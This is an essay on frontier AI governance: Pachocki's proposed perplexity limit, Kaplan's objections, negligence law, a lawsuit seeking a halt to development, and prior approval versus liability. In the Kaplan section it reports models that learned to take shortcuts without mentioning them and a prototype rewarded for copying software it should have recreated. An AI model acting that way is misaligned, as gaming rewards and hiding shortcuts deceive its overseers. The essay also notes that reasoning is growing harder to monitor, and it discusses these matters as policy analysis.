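Any rule about a "much stronger" model needs a way to measure strength. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then:

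loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, which has a natural logarithm of about −3.22. The loss is therefore 3.22 ÷ 4, or about 0.80, and the perplexity is about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

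OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019 and now tests models on internal code kept out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published losses translate as follows.

| Point in OpenAI's record | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) |
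|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Small changes in this number have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki gives the example of a successor to today's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning. This example is sensible, since OpenAI has reported that such reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

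A limit on perplexity would have an advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws. Engineers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold permits stronger models every year, while a perplexity limit would take those gains into account. Companies also know a model's perplexity before they release it or train it for particular tasks, which leaves time to act. The limit would affect current work because perplexity is still improving (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

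The companies' figures are not currently comparable, however, because each company tests on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 84. If one company splits the passage into 105 tokens and the other into 120, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.70, and only the second model appears to have reached a limit of 0.70. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would mostly fix this. The companies would also need to use the same test text, which an outside body would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it.

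### Kaplan's objections to a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

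He has strong evidence that loss doesn't capture all of a model's capabilities. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from training done after the loss was measured.

Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models with downloadable weights, reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the finding applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be one of the largest slowdowns anyone has proposed. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on other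 ways to improve their models.

Developers could also game the limit fairly easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Suppose a model has a loss of 0.66 and the limit requires a loss of at least 0.70. The developer trains the model to give a probability of only 0.7% to one token in every hundred, which raises the loss on those tokens to about 5. The average becomes 0.99 × 0.66 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.703, so the model passes even though it predicts the other 99% of tokens as well as before. An outside tester who saw the loss on each token would quickly notice this, but a developer reporting a single average from private code would not have to mention it.

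Kaplan's third and most serious objection is that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning went wrong at Google, where an accidental penalty taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, and at OpenAI, where a grader rewarded a prototype for copying software it was supposed to recreate. A limit only on pretraining would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning. They are already expanding its use, so the limit would make an existing problem worse.

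These weaknesses don't defeat Pachocki's full proposal, which acknowledges several of them and calls for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A combined rule could limit both loss and scores on hard tasks, and count a model as over the limit if it crossed either threshold. Larsen and colleagues similarly conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development, and could be one part of a better system.

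The lack of an outside checker is a bigger weakness than the choice of measure. According to The Rupture Brief, a related essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November names no outside verifier or government overseer. Under OpenAI's version, the companies would set the limits, measure their own models and decide whether they had met the milestone. Kaplan's article, by contrast, raises the possibility of evaluators inside companies.

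### How voluntary standards reach a courtroom

Courts can give voluntary standards some legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. To decide what was reasonable, a court can look at what other companies do and at standards the industry has published. Departing from a common practice is evidence of negligence and following it is evidence of care, though neither is usually conclusive.

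The classic American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Neither tug had a working radio, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. The appeals court still held the owners liable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

An AI company could face a similar argument. Suppose five leading developers require staff to pause a test if they cannot explain a serious alert within 30 minutes, as OpenAI now does, and a sixth has no such rule. If the sixth company's agents then damage another business, the sixth company will have trouble arguing that the precaution was unknown or too expensive. A signatory to the White House Accord that never hired an auditor could have the same trouble. Even if all six companies had weak rules, a court could find them all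 negligent.

A developer that publishes a demanding rule and then breaks it gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. This makes voluntary commitments more valuable than their critics suggest, but it also discourages companies from making them. Courts often lessen the deterrent by treating a company's breach of its own policy as only one piece of evidence, since a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. Standards written by an independent body would help more, because no company could weaken them to protect itself.

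### Asking a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, whereas most negligence cases seek money after the harm. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

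California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. A private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted resources from its other work to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to bring the case. Florida's attorney general has also gone to court. State attorneys general can usually bring a case more easily, because they sue on behalf of the public and do not have to show a loss of their own.

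The nonprofits will find it much harder to persuade a judge that building a model is itself an unfair practice, because no legislature has banned it and several have passed laws on the assumption that it will continue. The executives' warnings are relevant evidence of what the companies knew. But if these warnings become the main basis for liability, executives will stop giving them, and the public will lose one of its better sources of information.

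A judge who agreed with the nonprofits would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, who measures them, and what a company must do to resume. Those are a regulator's decisions, and a court has no technical staff to make them. The order would also bind only the five defendants. A narrower order seems more realistic and might do more good. For example, after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a judge could bar a company from running hacking tests until an independent expert confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet.

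### Prior approval or liability after harm

The main advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict the harm in advance. A company that must pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for dangers that aren't on a regulator's list of tests. Liability also applies to internal tests as much as to products, and it doesn't delay safe models. An approval agency will tend to be too slow, because it gets blamed for every harmful model it approves and hardly ever for holding back a useful one. If it had delayed a model that was good at finding software flaws, the victims of attacks that the model could have prevented would never have known that the delay had harmed them.

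The case for prior approval is that lawsuits cannot repair some harms. In a 1984 paper comparing liability with safety regulation, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability deters too little when a defendant cannot pay for all the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Both can happen with frontier AI. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and its developer has assets of $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that eliminated the risk would be worth its cost to society, but a company that cared only about money would refuse it. Courts may also be unable to trace a biological attack to the model used to help plan it, and a large enough catastrophe could stop the courts from functioning.

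Insurance can narrow the gap if the law requires developers to carry enough of it. But insurers need loss records to set prices, and none exist for the worst AI risks, so insurers would depend on the same uncertain estimates as everyone else.

Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as a break-in at another company, where victims can identify the developer and the developer can pay. Prior approval is worthwhile only for the few models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and it should cover their internal use as well as their release. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to combine regulation with liability, which seems right provided that approval does not protect a company from later lawsuits. Otherwise a developer would have little reason to report a danger that the agency had missed.

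The approval rule also needs a default for when the agency runs out of time. Blocking the model by default would let an understaffed agency stop every new model without giving a reason, while approving it by default would let a company wait out the review. A reasonable compromise is to let the model go ahead after 60 days unless the agency gives specific reasons for stopping it, with one extension allowed if the company has withheld evidence. The agency would need enough qualified testers to reach a view in that time, and CAISI would have to grow considerably to do this.
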